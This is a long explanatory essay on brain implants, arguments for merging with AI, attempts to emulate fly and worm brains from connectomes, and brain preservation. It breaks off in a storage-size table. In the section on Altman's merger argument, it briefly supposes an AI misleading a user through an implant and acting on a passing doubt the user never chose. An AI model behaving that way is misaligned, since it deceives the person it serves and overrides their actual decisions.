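No implant is known to have raised a healthy person above the normal human range in any mental ability. One reason is that surgeons have hardly tried, since they can rarely justify risking bleeding or infection in a healthy person. Animal experiments suggest that implants could add some abilities. In 2013 Eric Thomson and colleagues connected an infrared detector to the touch area of rats' brains, and within weeks the rats used it to find light they could not see. But people can already detect infrared light with a camera, so a healthy person would need a much better reason to have surgery.

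Skills would be harder to add than senses. Jiang points out that a pianist's ability depends not only on patterns in her brain but also on the strength and shape of her hands, her hearing, and years of correcting errors. A copy of those patterns would not fit someone else's hands. Brain stimulation might speed up practice but would not replace it.

### The case for merging with AI

Musk has argued that people need implants because they cannot exchange information with computers fast enough. In a 2018 remark that Zheng and Meister quote, he said that fingers are "just too slow" and described Neuralink's long-term purpose as a high-bandwidth link that would make people "symbiotic with AI". Zheng and Meister call the belief behind this "the Musk illusion". They explain that people feel as if they could have about a thousand thoughts at once because they could have any one of them in the next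 second. They suggest that Musk use a telephone instead, since they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second.

An implant would probably help a healthy person very little. Someone who types at an average speed could triple their output by dictating, which needs no surgery. Even if the true limit on human output were 50 bits per second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range, a perfect implant would be only about four times as fast as speech. The limit also matters less as AI gets better at working out what people want, because a short request can then set off days of work.

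Understanding what the AI has done is more likely to be the bottleneck. If a team of AI agents produces 100,000 words of analysis in an hour, a person needs about seven hours to read it at 240 words a minute. An implant that put the text straight into the brain would save time only if the person could also understand it faster, and no trial has shown that implants speed up understanding. If people cannot check AI's work any faster, Hanson's argument that implants would not protect jobs is hard to refute.

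Musk's argument depends on a stream of thought faster than speech, but the trials so far give no sign of one. Trial participant T15's implant uses signals meant for his mouth, and he still speaks more slowly than a healthy person. Musk's best reply is that no one has yet measured a healthy brain with a good implant, so nobody can rule out a faster stream.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in his blog essay *The Merge* (2017) that humans and superhuman AI would come into conflict if they were separate species that both wanted to be dominant. He thought a merger was probably the best outcome because everyone would then be on one team. He said it could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot.

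Bandwidth matters less to this argument, because a few bits can be enough to steer a powerful machine, just as a one-bit veto can stop a war. But joining an AI to a brain does not give the two the same goals. A person who relies on AI to describe the options can be misled through an implant as easily as through a screen. Altman's argument therefore works only if someone can already build an AI whose goals match its user's, and such an AI would be much less of a threat even without the implant.

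An implant might help to build that trust by giving the AI better information about what its user thinks. Perkins and colleagues suggest that spare capacity could carry signals about mood or about noticing an error. An AI might then pause when its user senses that something is wrong, before the user can explain what. This is the most promising version of the idea, because it uses information that people don't normally put into words. It also makes Jiang's distinction more important, since an AI that treated a passing doubt as a decision to stop would be acting on something its user never chose.

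Altman has since co-founded a company, Merge Labs, to pursue the idea. It launched in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and other investors. It aims to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes placed in brain tissue, but it had no results from human trials when it launched. Interfaces that don't require surgery would be much easier to test on healthy people. Existing non-surgical devices are slow. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) found that a commercial headband conveyed less than 0.5 bits per second, compared with about 5 or 6 for an ordinary mouse. Merge Labs' technology is different and may do much better, though a better sensor would not make its user think faster.

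### Sense of agency and the removal of implants

T15 first moved his cursor by imagining his hand on a mouse. Over time, he told the researchers, he stopped thinking about his hand and moved the cursor by "intuition". People describe practised skills in the same way, which suggests that an implant can come to feel like part of its user.

How responsible a user feels for an implant's actions depends on what he sees and feels in return. Andrea Serino and colleagues (2022) studied a paralysed man whose implant moved his hand by stimulating his forearm muscles. When they made the feedback differ from the movement he had intended, he felt less responsible for the action. Nobody has run a similar test on the words that a language model chooses for a speech implant. If T15 means "goat" and the screen shows "coat", he will notice. A fluent sentence slightly different from the one he intended would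 be easier to accept as his own.

An implant can change a person's sense of self without controlling anything. In a trial that began in Australia in 2010, the company NeuroVista gave 15 people with epilepsy a device that monitored their brain activity and used coloured lights to warn them when a seizure was likely. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues (2019) interviewed six of them. One woman said the device had become part of her and gave her the confidence to do what she wanted. Another patient felt less in control because of the warnings and became depressed.

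The company ran out of money, and the participants had to have their devices removed. Rita Leggett, the woman who had come to rely on hers, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that she and her husband had offered to remortgage their house to buy it. She had to give it up, and she told Gilbert that she had lost herself.

Devices that stimulate the brain raise the opposite worry, that the user's feelings might not be their own. Eran Klein and colleagues (2016) interviewed people who had received deep brain stimulation for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. One wondered "how much is you anymore". Others saw the stimulation as a treatment that let them be themselves again.

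These accounts come from a few patients, usually interviewed afterwards, so they cannot show how common such reactions are. Serious illness can also change a person's sense of self with or without an implant. But the accounts do show that removing a device can deprive a patient of much more than a convenient tool, and that the decision to remove it may depend on a company's finances. Even successful trials often end with the device being removed. Ian Burkhart, who was paralysed in a diving accident, regained some use of his hand through an implant that he could use only in a laboratory. Surgeons removed it in 2021 after an infection, and he lost that movement again.

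## Experiments that map and simulate whole brains

T15's implant decodes his attempted speech using 256 electrodes, although a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Decoding speech takes only a small sample of neural activity, but emulating a brain would require data on almost every neuron. No one can collect that data from a person, so most whole-brain experiments use worms, fish and flies.

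Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap treated brain emulation as an engineering problem. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress on three steps toward it: mapping a brain's structure, recording its activity, and running a model built from both.

Mapping requires a dead brain, which researchers fix chemically and cut into slices tens of nanometres thick. They photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, such as cutting one neuron in two or joining two together. In 1986, John White and colleagues published the first complete map, of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. It took them 15 years, and they traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens. Several fruit flies now have complete maps. The largest dense map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000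 neurons. A human sample of similar size contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked only 104.

A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue to as much as 20 times its size so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses. Dyes can then mark the receptors and other proteins that electron microscopes mostly don't show.

Recording neural activity requires a living brain and lags far behind mapping. Most large recordings use a protein that makes active neurons glow. The best cover about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain or half of a worm's neurons, usually at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to separate individual spikes. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that researchers can record a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Recording all 70 million of a mouse's neurons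 200 times a second would require 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times as many. Recording a human brain at the same rate would require 17 trillion.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed. But it did not reproduce any real person's wiring, because the researchers had estimated the connections from an MRI scan, which cannot show single cells. They also gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, identifies a lack of experimental data as the main barrier to better emulations, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

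The worm illustrates this best, because scientists have had a complete map of its nervous system for 40 years and still have no emulation. A volunteer project called OpenWorm has been building one since 2011. Scientists have measured so few of the worm's ion channels that the project had to borrow values from other animals, and its model can do little more than crawl. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of 136 of the worm's neurons, zigzags towards a chemical as a real worm does. Its builders tuned its synapses to match recorded activity. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated single neurons and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of neurons. They found that signals often travelled differently from what the map predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that spread beyond their synapses.

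### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most models of the whole fly brain use a very simple neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has a voltage v and an input g, which change according to two equations:

τ_m × dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

τ_s × dg/dt = −g

In the first equation, the voltage "leaks" back towards its resting value v₀ while the input pushes it up or down. In the second, the input fades. In a model of the fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, v₀ is −52 millivolts, τ_m is 20 milliseconds and τ_s is 5 milliseconds. When v passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, v returns to −52, and the neuron does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. In each neuron it connects to, g then changes by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, rising if the sending neuron excites others and falling if it inhibits them.

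If one neuron has ten excitatory synapses onto another, a single spike adds 2.75 millivolts to g. Solving the equations shows that the second neuron's voltage then rises by at most 0.43 millivolts, peaking about 9 milliseconds later. The second neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so about 17 such neurons would have to fire together.

The model leaves out much of the brain's biology. Its connection strengths never change, so the network cannot learn. It has no neuromodulators, the chemicals that make a hungry fly react differently from a full one, and it ignores the shapes of neurons. It also lacks electrical synapses, because the maps it uses record only chemical ones.

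Leaving out electrical synapses can disable a whole behaviour. A fly's giant fibre neuron triggers its escape jump, partly through electrical synapses onto the motor neuron for the jump muscle. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, found only 13 chemical synapses between the two neurons in their map. When they made the giant fibre fire in simulation, the motor neuron did not fire. It responded only after they added the equivalent of 104 synapses on each side by hand.

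Even so, Shiu's model, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, worked surprisingly well. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. They also used the model to predict which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions. They took every parameter from earlier work except synapse strength, which they set so that sugar would activate the proboscis motor neuron. The model's response to sugar was therefore not an independent success, though the results held up when they changed the strength by 30 per cent. The other predictions are good evidence that wiring alone contains a lot of information about what a brain does.

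### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video showing a flickering picture of a brain beside a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* attributes the fly's behaviour to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

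Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team, which included Shiu, connected his brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. When the simulated fly touches virtual sugar or dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then checks a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. The team chose by hand how these few neurons' activity would translate into commands such as "walk forward" or "turn left". Controllers in the body model, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs.

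In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into steps, and Eon simulated none of them. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) adds that even random signals could produce movement that looks like walking, because the body's controllers smooth out their input. The flickering brain activity came mostly from a separate model of the fly's visual system, which Eon describes as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affected the fly's behavior.

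The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who has long advocated preserving brains for later uploading, called the video misleading. He thinks that researchers mainly lack measurements of how each type of neuron and synapse in the fly behaves, and that collecting them will take many more years.

Andregg replied in *The Verge* that uploading comes in levels. Preserving Hope objects that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, as is any brain model that uses real wiring. The critics have the better case about the word "upload", and Eon itself warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can reproduce a fly's behaviour. Connecting the brain model to a body was still useful work. But to show that the brain model mattered, Eon would have needed to put a scrambled brain model in the same body and find that the fly behaved worse.

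### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) went further by connecting a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body went to the worm's sensory neurons through random connections. An artificial neural network then learned, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs.

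The fly walked very realistically even though the neurons controlling it were modeled on those of a worm, which has no legs. All the learning took place in the artificial network, and Brunton and colleagues argue that randomly connected neurons would have done just as well as the worm's. Lifelike movement is therefore no evidence that a brain model is accurate if a trained network connects it to the body. Reviewers at the journal *eLife* considered the evidence for this solid but asked for more extensive analysis.

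In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a controller with the structure of the fly's connectome and trained it to walk and fly. In sharp turns, its heading was off by 8.3 degrees on average, compared with 13.6 for a network with shuffled connections and 13.9 for a standard artificial network. This suggests that a fly's wiring is a good starting point for learning to move a fly's body.

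The controller's walking does not show that it works the way a fly does. Jin and colleagues counted glutamate as exciting neurons, whereas Shiu's model treats it as inhibiting them, the effect experimenters have measured in the part of the fly's brain that processes smell. If the controller walks well even with many of its signals probably reversed, walking well is weak evidence that the biology is right.

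### How shuffled networks work as controls

Minnick and colleagues ran a connectome as they found it, without training, and compared it with shuffled copies. Suppose neuron A excites B through 20 synapses and C inhibits D through 5. After a shuffle, A might excite D through 20 synapses and C inhibit B through 5. Every neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections, but with different partners. If the real network can do something that the shuffled ones cannot, the ability must depend on which neurons connect to which.

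There are gentler ways to shuffle, and they show how much of the wiring a behaviour needs. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, applied several to the feeding response, using connectomes from a female and a male fly:

| What the shuffle changes | Response of the feeding neuron to sugar |
|---|---|
| Targets, across the whole nervous system | None |
| Targets, within a broad class of neurons | None |
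| Targets, within the same cell type | About normal or stronger |
| Only the number of synapses in each connection | Almost none |

Feeding therefore depends on which types of cell connect and how strongly, but hardly at all on which individual cells within a type connect. If this holds for other behaviours, a model of a typical fly could tolerate many small errors in the map, but a copy of a particular individual might not, since the differences between individuals could lie in exactly those details.

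A single comparison between the real network and a few shuffled copies is weak evidence that the wiring matters. With five copies, the real network would score highest or lowest one time in three even if the wiring made no difference. Muñoz Arias relied mainly on results that held for different kinds of shuffle and in both flies.

### The dispute over the odour-seeking fly

In October 2026 Minnick and colleagues reported the most impressive result so far for an untrained connectome. They simulated 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, using Shiu's published settings, and put the network in the NeuroMechFly body. Twenty simulated flies explored nine walled arenas containing 32 odour sources in total. On average they reached 95 per cent of the sources, while flies with shuffled connections reached 18 per cent.

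The network did not control the turns by itself, however. Twenty times a second, a rule that the researchers had written by hand compared the odour on the fly's left and right, and multiplied the stride of the legs on the stronger side by

1 − 0.8 × e × v

Here e measures how lopsided the odour is, from 0 to 1. The network supplied only v, the "valence", which is the activity of output neurons that promote approach minus the activity of those that promote avoidance. These neurons are in the mushroom body, a part of the brain involved in learning about smells. The average valence was 1.41 for the real network and 0.11 for the shuffled ones. If e is 0.5, the fly with the real network shortens its strides on the odour side to 44 per cent of normal and turns sharply towards the source. With a shuffled network, those strides shrink only to 96 per cent, so the fly walks almost straight on.

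In November, Muñoz Arias rebuilt the loop from the published description and tested the rule separately. The table gives the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

| | Real wiring | Shuffled | Mushroom body disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnick and colleagues | 30.25 | 5.8 | 3.45 |
| Rebuilt loop | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Rebuilt loop, valence fixed at 1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

With the odour rule switched off, the fly with real wiring reached 1.9 sources, the same as a random walk, although its network still produced the full valence. With the rule on and the valence fixed, even a fly with a disconnected mushroom body navigated successfully. The navigation therefore came from the rule, and the wiring affected it only by setting the size of the valence.

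The rebuild is not an exact copy. Muñoz Arias had to fill gaps in the published description, and the rebuild scored more than 15 percentage points below the original, exceeding the limit set in advance. But the original experiments point to the same conclusion. When Minnick and colleagues fixed the valence at 1.44 in a simpler arena with three sources, flies without a working mushroom body reached all three, and shuffled flies reached 2.55 on average. The researchers conceded that this did not show that the connectome computes the turn.

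Their paper also suggests that the valence contained little information about the odour. In the unmodified network, 68 per cent of the mushroom body's main cells fired in response to an odour, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly, and the mushroom body's output was almost the same for every odour they tried. Minnick and colleagues also replayed a fly's leg movements from a rotated starting position without sensory feedback, and the fly reached only 2 per cent of the odour sources. This shows that the fly needed feedback, but the feedback that steered it towards odours went through the hand-written rule.

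Other results do not depend on the rule. Outside the body, the researchers tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, using criteria written down beforehand. Seven passed, including those for sugar, bitter tastes and approaching objects. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 per cent of its target's input. These results are better evidence of what a connectome can do by itself than a fly finding its food.

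### Reflexes without walking or flight

Muñoz Arias also tested how much behaviour the two connectomes could produce without help. Both extended the proboscis in response to sugar in every run. When something pushed a leg joint, both activated muscles that resisted the push. This reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles or motors moving the legs, so it seems to come from the wiring rather than the details of the body.

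The circuits for single legs also produced a rhythm like that of walking, but only in a simpler model that tracks each neuron's average firing rate. With spiking neurons, at most 5 per cent of runs had any rhythm. The six legs did not coordinate in either model. The simulated fly could not stay upright, and it tipped over when it tried to step. In the air it tipped past 45 degrees within about a quarter of a second. It flew only with a controller trained on real flights, though signals from the connectome could still set the direction in which that controller turned.

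There are at least three possible reasons. The number of synapses in a connection may be a poor guide to its strength. The models lack neuromodulators and most electrical synapses. The simulated body may also respond to forces differently from a real fly's, which would make balancing harder. Testing each explanation requires different experiments, and nobody yet knows how much each contributes.

Only the male fly's connectome produced a take-off signal in response to a looming dark disc. This difference may not be biological, because part of the female's visual system is incomplete in the data. Even if it is, one fly of each sex is too few to show a difference between the sexes.

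### What it would cost to map a mouse or a human

Mapping the worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* uses budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one.

| | Neurons | Cost at $100 per neuron | Budget | Budget per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $14 million | – | – |
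| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | $1 billion | $14 |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | $100 billion | $1.16 |

The cost per neuron would have to fall about sevenfold for the mouse and 86-fold for the human. These figures understate the problem because a mammal's neurons are much larger than a fly's. Schons writes that checking a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while checking a mouse neuron can take 40 hours. At that rate, checking a whole mouse brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or 1.4 million people working for a year.

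Automation has changed this estimate more than anything else. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human checking. Google has since released PATHFINDER, software that Schons says cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, checking would cost about $90–260 million, and the total would be well below $1 billion.

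The cost of a human connectome is much less certain. Schons estimates about $100 billion by multiplying the cost for a mouse by 1,000, roughly the ratio of neurons. But microscopes have to scan the whole volume of the brain, and by the summary's figures a human brain is about 3,000 times as large as a mouse's. The images would fill more than two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) before compression.

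A complete map of a brain's wiring would not include recordings of its neurons' activity. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent anyone from recording every neuron in a mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure determines activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying those rules to mammals. According to the summary, emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The failures with flies are a reason to emulate a small animal first, since a human connectome would be of limited use to researchers who could not simulate a walking fly from its connectome.

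### How to tell whether an animal has been emulated

Schons argues that an emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, some cells other than neurons, modulating chemicals such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and connections that change with experience. No existing model has all of these. But a model could have them all and still be wrong, so researchers must also test how it behaves.

The Carboncopies Foundation wants the test to cover the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. For example, a digital fly should have the same internal compass as a living one, and the memories of the particular fly it copies. Experiments with flies suggest a rigorous version of this test. Researchers could teach two flies to avoid different odours, record as much of their brain activity as possible, and then map both brains. They would fix the connections between each brain model and its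 virtual body in advance, without any trained network or steering rule that could produce the behaviour in the model's place.

Each model should then avoid the odour its own fly had learned to avoid. It should also predict recordings its builders had never seen, including the effects of switching particular neurons on or off. Its errors should be no larger than the differences between the fly's responses on repeated trials, which is close to the standard Sandberg and Bostrom suggested. Finally, it should do better than a shuffled network, a simple script and the model of the other fly. The last comparison is the hardest test, and the only one that would distinguish an upload of one animal from a good model of its species.

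The closest thing to the necessary data comes from a larval zebrafish. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 of its neurons while it performed tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

Nobody could run the full test on a human brain, because nobody could record enough of the person's neurons first. The builders would have to trust rules that had passed the test in smaller animals. Schons also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people. Such a model might reproduce how a human brain works, but it would not have any particular person's memories, so it would not be an upload of anyone.

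## Preserving brains and storing digital minds

Nobody can yet scan and emulate a human brain, so anyone who hopes to be uploaded but is dying now would need their brain to last until someone can, which might take decades or centuries. If the upload worked, somebody would have to look after its files, perhaps for even longer. Preserving the brain depends mainly on chemistry and fast surgery, while storing the files depends mainly on money and trust.

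### How to stop a brain from decaying

Cold slows decay because it slows chemical reactions. Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* gives the rule of thumb that every 10 °C of cooling halves their speed. But ordinary freezing fills the brain with ice crystals, which crush its cells. Cryonics organisations, which store dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them, try to avoid ice by vitrification. They pump antifreeze through the blood vessels until it has replaced much of the brain's water, then cool the brain until it hardens into a glass without forming crystals.

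Antifreeze also draws water out of the cells, so the brain shrinks. Greg Fahy and colleagues saw no ice damage in vitrified rabbit brains, but the shrinkage was bad enough to obscure the anatomy, according to an abstract on the Lifeboat Foundation's website.

Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation deals with this by fixing the brain before most of the antifreeze goes in. Technicians wash the blood out of the vessels, then pump in glutaraldehyde, a relative of the formaldehyde that embalmers use. It kills the cells but holds them in shape by tying neighbouring proteins together. The technicians can then raise the concentration of antifreeze over hours, slowly enough that the cells don't shrink. Another chemical helps the antifreeze pass from the blood vessels into the brain. Finally, they cool the brain for storage.

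After fixation, the brain can never work again as living tissue, at least with any technology now in sight. McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), in *Biostasis*, explain that fixation preserves structure very well but alters the brain's molecules, while vitrification alone avoids this change but exposes the brain to toxic concentrations of antifreeze. Fixation therefore makes sense mostly for people who expect someone to read their brain and rebuild their mind as software. Kenneth Hayworth, who runs the Brain Preservation Foundation, has called it "cryonics for uploaders".

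Hayworth's Brain Preservation Foundation had offered a prize for preserving the connections across a whole large mammal brain in a form that could last for centuries. In 2018 it awarded $80,000 to the company 21st Century Medicine, where Aurelia Song and Fahy had developed the method and used it on a pig. Hayworth watched the procedure, and the judges used an electron microscope to examine samples from different parts of the rewarmed brain in three dimensions. They could follow neurons through the samples, though nobody could have imaged the entire brain. In its announcement, *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*, the foundation said it did not support offering the method to patients, because one success in a laboratory is little evidence of quality control.

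### The 14-minute limit

The pig whose preserved brain won the prize was unconscious, but its heart was still beating when pumps took over its circulation. Doctors cannot legally do this to a person. In Oregon, a terminally ill patient with less than six months to live can take lethal drugs prescribed by a doctor, but the preservation team can start only after the patient is declared dead.

By then the blood vessels are starting to close. The cells lining the smallest vessels swell, blood cells get stuck, and fluid can no longer reach parts of the brain. Song now runs research at Nectome, a company she co-founded to preserve people, and spent years adapting her method to this delay. The team gives a blood thinner before death and has cut the surgery to about five minutes in pigs.

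Song, Anna LaVergne and Borys Wróbel, all of Nectome, described the result in a 2026 preprint, whose abstract appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*. They report well-preserved brains with traceable connections, as long as the blood washout starts within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest.

The 14-minute figure is based on very few animals. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (Kalfus, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method worked in one pig after 13.8 minutes and failed in two others after 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. The limit for these pigs could be anywhere between 14 and 18 minutes, and a single success is weak evidence that the method would usually work at 14.

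Kalfus and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of how well fluid or blood gets through the brain after circulation stops. In one group of rabbits, fluid reached the whole brain after delays of under 5 minutes, but only about half of it after 15. The review found no sharp cut-off across the studies, partly because researchers measured success in different ways. Some of the blockage was reversible. In another group of rabbits, fluid failed to reach 44 per cent of the brain area after 15 minutes without circulation, but only 5 per cent after blood flow was restored for two hours. Giving rabbits the drug mannitol beforehand cut the blocked area from 51 to 8 per cent. Cooling an animal before its heart stops probably extends the limit much further.

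So 14 minutes looks more like a limit of present methods than of biology. But Kalfus and colleagues also found that nobody has replicated a protocol that reliably reaches nearly the whole brain after a delay of any length. They work for preservation organisations, and Wróbel co-wrote both the review and the pig preprint, so independent tests are clearly needed.

Nectome sells preservation at a list price of about $250,000. Harms, an AI researcher who visited the laboratory, reports in *Nectome* that the company offered advance discounts that could bring this down to $20,000. Harms bought two. The company had not yet preserved a customer when sales began.

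### Human brains after longer delays

Harms estimates that most cryonics customers wait more than a day between legal death and preservation. The few published images from human brains suggest that much of the structure survives such delays, but probably not enough to trace the connections between neurons.

In 2018, MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind uploading service* reported that Nectome began preserving its first human brain, an elderly woman's, two and a half hours after she died. Song considers a later brain her best. It came from a 46-year-old man with ALS, and she began preserving it about 90 minutes after he died. Fluid never reached some regions of that brain, and Hayworth thought that nobody could trace the connections even in a region it did reach.

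Synapses can remain visible even after longer delays. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* describes pieces of cortex from a man whose brain had been short of oxygen for two days before he died, with a further delay of three hours after death. After four years in liquid nitrogen, the samples were badly shrunken, but researchers could still identify synapses. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (2026) describes a woman's brain that pathologists removed 20 hours after death and soaked in fixative. Synapses were visible there too, though the tissue was full of small holes.

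A visible synapse is of little use if nobody can tell which neurons it joins. An axon may pass through hundreds of damaged spots on its way to a synapse. If software has a 99 per cent chance of following the axon correctly through each spot, its chance of getting through 100 is only 37 per cent. Some researchers hope that future software will trace axons across the damage by matching the mixture of molecules on either side, since each neuron's mixture may be distinctive. This could recover the connections in many damaged brains, but nobody has shown that it works.

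Successfully pumping fixative through a brain does not guarantee that its cells are well preserved. Kalfus and colleagues cite a study of 77 body donors in which fixative still reached parts of some brains six to eight days after death. But in *Perfusion quality does not necessarily predict ultrastructural preservation after hyperosmotic brain perfusion* (2026), Slaughter, Garrood and colleagues used an electron microscope to examine three human brains that looked well perfused on scans, and found shrunken cells and distorted membranes. They blamed ingredients in their solution that drew out too much water. A preservation company that checked its work only with scans would have missed the damage.

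Even a well-fixed brain must be stored in a way that limits decay. The original method stored brains as glass at very low temperatures, whereas Nectome plans to keep whole bodies at about −32 °C, which is much cheaper and, with enough antifreeze, avoids ice. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) reports the company's estimate, projected from chemistry, that key molecules would degrade by as little as 0.1 per cent over 6,000 years at around −35 °C. By Song and Dever's rule of thumb, 6,000 years at that temperature would cause as much decay as about 130 years at room temperature, so the estimate can hold only if fixed tissue is extraordinarily stable or cold slows its decay far more than the rule suggests.

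Some evidence suggests that preserved brains are stable. Nectome kept half of a preserved rat brain at 60 °C for 12 hours, and it looked almost as good as the half kept cold. By the same rule, though, those 12 hours equal only about eight days at room temperature. Fixed brains in jars of fluid keep their shape for decades, but their chemistry changes. *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (2026) cites studies in which antibodies gradually stopped binding to some of the proteins.

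### Memory in a brain that has stopped

Preserving a brain is worth doing only if memories can survive without ongoing brain activity. Good evidence that they can comes from deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, a technique used in operations on the heart and aorta. Surgeons cool the patient, often to around 20 °C, and stop the blood flow for about half an hour. The brain's measurable electrical activity ceases, yet patients generally wake up with their long-term memories. In *Structural brain preservation*, McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) also cite people who recovered after avalanches had left them deeply chilled. McKenzie and colleagues expect short-term memory to be lost, so a preserved person would probably lose at least the last few minutes before death.

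Cold patients are not frozen, and their molecules keep moving. In 2015, Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco went further with the worm *C. elegans*, training young worms to associate a smell with food and then freezing or vitrifying them. The revived worms still responded to the smell. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), by a group that includes one of them, acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated the result and that it provides little evidence about mammals.

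The best evidence from mammals comes from slices of mouse brain a third of a millimetre thick. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, soaked slices containing the hippocampus in increasing concentrations of antifreeze and cooled them with liquid nitrogen at an estimated 130 °C per second. They stored the slices in a glassy state for up to a week. After rewarming, the neurons fired and signalled to each other again. The slices used 24 per cent less oxygen than fresh ones, but so did slices that had only been soaked in antifreeze, which means the chemicals caused nearly all the damage.

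German and colleagues also tested long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse after intense use, which most neuroscientists think helps form memories. A burst of stimulation strengthened one kind of synapse by 58 per cent in fresh slices and 38 per cent in vitrified ones, a difference that could be chance because each group had only seven or eight slices. The vitrified tissue could still do something like learning. But the mice had not been taught anything beforehand, so the researchers had no particular memory to look for and could not test whether old memories survived.

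All these brains and slices started working again by themselves, so nobody had to understand how they stored anything. A fixed brain can't restart, so someone would have to read it. That would be like reconstructing a computer's data from photographs of its chips. Even photographs that showed every part would be useless to someone who didn't know how the parts store data. Scientists have roughly this problem with the worm, whose nervous system they have mapped but still cannot emulate. They also don't know whether a memory depends on molecular details that fixation alters or that no scan records.

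A stronger test would add a delay to the experiment with two flies that had learned to avoid different odours. Researchers would fix both brains, store them for a year, then map them and give the maps to colleagues who did not know which fly had learned to avoid which odour. If the colleagues could match the flies to the odours correctly across many such pairs, this would show that the method preserves at least one kind of memory in readable form. Nobody has yet done this with any preserved brain.

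### How much space a mind takes up

If researchers could one day read a preserved human brain with an electron microscope, they would have to cut it into slices, so the images would become the main record of the person.

Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) imaged about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, and the raw images filled 1,400 terabytes. Images of a whole human brain, which has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would fill about 1.7 billion terabytes at the same resolution.

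A list of synapses is far smaller. The Brain Preservation Foundation puts the number of synapses at 150 trillion. If the list groups them by the neuron that sends the signal, each entry only needs to identify the neuron that receives it. There are 86 billion possible receivers, which takes 37 bits. Thomas Bartol and colleagues (2015) found about 26 distinguishable sizes of synapse in a rat's hippocampus, and size is a fair guide to strength, so another 5 bits can record that. The total is

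150 trillion × 42 bits ≈ 6,300 trillion bits ≈ 0.8 petabytes

| What is stored | Size in petabytes | 30-terabyte drives |
|---|---|---|
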